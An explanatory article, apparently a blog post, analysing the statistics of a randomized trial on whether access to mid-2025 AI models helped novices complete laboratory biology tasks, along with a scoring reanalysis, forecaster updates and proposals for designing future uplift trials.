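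If the superforecasters' predictions had been exactly right, the trial would have had less than a 50 percent chance of a significant result. Active Site approached the forecasters in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. If it had asked them before recruiting participants, it could have enlarged the trial or chosen an easier main outcome.

### Combining the five tasks

The main outcome had only nine successes, so the team also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, which together had 279 successes out of 765 combinations of person and task.

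Like the mixed-effects model for Turing tests, this model allows for differences in skill between participants. It also pulls uncertain estimates, including the effect of AI on each task, towards an average. For the core sequence, the estimated risk ratio became 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the model and its prior assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because the model also used results from tasks where the AI group had done better.

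The team then used the model to predict AI's effect on a new task of the same general kind. The estimate was about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI would help at all.

This prediction is less certain than the direct results. Five tasks are too few to show how much the effect of AI varies from task to task, so the prediction depends partly on the prior assumptions. More than three quarters of the successes came from the two easiest tasks, measuring liquids and growing cells. The effects on single tasks are hard to interpret because participants could choose what to work on, and some tasks became available only later or after success at another.

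The team chose the pooled analysis after low completion rates had become a problem. They report four versions of the model with broadly similar overall estimates, so the result doesn't depend on picking a favorable version. The pooled estimate is a better guess at the size of the effect than the 0.79 based on nine successes, and it is useful for planning the next trial. But it is weaker evidence that AI helped than the same result from a planned test would be, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

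A ratio of 1.4 can also compound across steps. If AI raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of three independent steps, it would raise the chance of completing all three about 2.7-fold. The increase would be smaller if, as in this trial, the same people tended to succeed at every step.

### Measuring partial progress

The registered plan also included an intermediate milestone for each task. In the cell task, for example, 75 percent of the AI group and 64 percent of the control group reached it. The AI group was ahead on three of the four main milestones and nearly level on the fourth, but none of the differences was significant.

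A finer analysis divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the final step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be, because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a few capable or persistent people can put their group ahead at many steps at once. The paper's model of how far each person got accounts for this, and gives probabilities between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

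The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02). The team had listed time to success as an exploratory outcome before unblinding, so this result deserves somewhat more weight than the pooled model's.

A graded outcome is useful only if each step is scored accurately. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis in which researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original scoring credited 56 people with requesting the correct materials, which was one step in assembling DNA. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

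The success rate for the hands-on work therefore rises from 21 percent (12 of 56) to 41 percent (12 of 29). Under the original scoring, most people seemed to know what to do but lack the manual skill. After the correction, about half of the 56 had already made a wrong decision that required no laboratory skill, often after bad advice from a model. The 41 percent may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. To compare the two groups at this step, researchers would need to recheck the control group's notebooks in the same way.

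### Did the AI help?

The case that AI gave no meaningful help is weak, because it rests on the main outcome and on the participants' own impressions. The main outcome can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, and both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, but impressions are weak evidence about effects.

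The trial rules out the large effects that many people expected. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in the control group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's, far below the 21.6-point difference in the trial's plan. If the AI group's true success rate had been 16 percent, as the superforecasters predicted, fewer than one in 200 such trials would have produced four or fewer successes among 77 people.

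The trial showed that access to mid-2025 models didn't enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, but it could not show whether AI doubled a small chance of success. In a large population, that doubling would mean twice as many people succeed. Modest help is the best-supported reading, mainly because of the results for growing cells and the partial progress. Active Site interprets its results similarly.

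The forecasters adjusted their views only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of them did not change their forecast. Part of the fall may have been unrelated to AI, since the control group had also done worse than expected.

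In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio isn't directly comparable to the laboratory one, because it measures accuracy on a problem set rather than completion of laboratory work. But the contrast suggests that a model can greatly improve novices' answers without improving their laboratory work nearly as much.

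### Other people and newer models

The trial may have underestimated what the models could do for a determined user. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be a good way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. Within the group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The paper presents this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the amount of use was not randomized, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

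In other ways the trial made the work easier than it would be elsewhere. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says it isn't yet known whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effects, and recommends treating them as one source of evidence among several.

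Critics also argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with training in biology knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a better model may help that person long before it helps a beginner. If so, a trial with novices would reveal the danger too late. The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts, so even a small change in what they can do could matter. Both groups seem worth testing, but a null result for one group shouldn't reassure anyone about the other.

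Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ widely in experience. One proposal is to have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. The trial of experienced programmers also had each participant work both with and without AI.

The models are also old now. Two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added during the trial, the second only four days before it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. This is plausible, especially for assembling DNA, where wrong advice did visible damage. However, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the newer models' answers without testing people in a laboratory, and the 2025 models' good answers had already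 led people to expect too much of them.

The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, while companies continue to test each new model with benchmarks. This approach suits models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, but not models it can't withdraw. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. According to the post, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

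### Designing the next trial

A larger pilot would have exposed the main problem, which was that fewer novices completed the core tasks than planned. Of 40 novices without AI, seven or eight would be expected to complete them at the planned rate of 18.8 percent, but only two or three at the actual rate. An eight-week pilot is expensive, so a team could instead recruit in waves and, after the first wave, check only the success rate for all groups combined. If it is too low, the team can recruit more people, allow more time or use a registered alternative outcome.

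Recruiting enough people to detect an effect is expensive when success is this rare. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent with 80 percent power would take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

A preregistered main outcome that grades partial progress would capture information from participants who don't complete the task. The graded steps should be hard enough to matter but easy enough that many participants pass them, and assessors should score what participants did rather than what they requested. Trials should still report the end-to-end result beside the graded score, because faster progress through the early steps has little value if everyone gets stuck at the same later step.

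Repeating the trial with newer models but the same size and main outcome could easily produce another inconclusive result. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to be 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. If they are right about 2030 and the control group stays at 6.6 percent, the 2030 repeat would have at best a one in four chance of detecting the difference.
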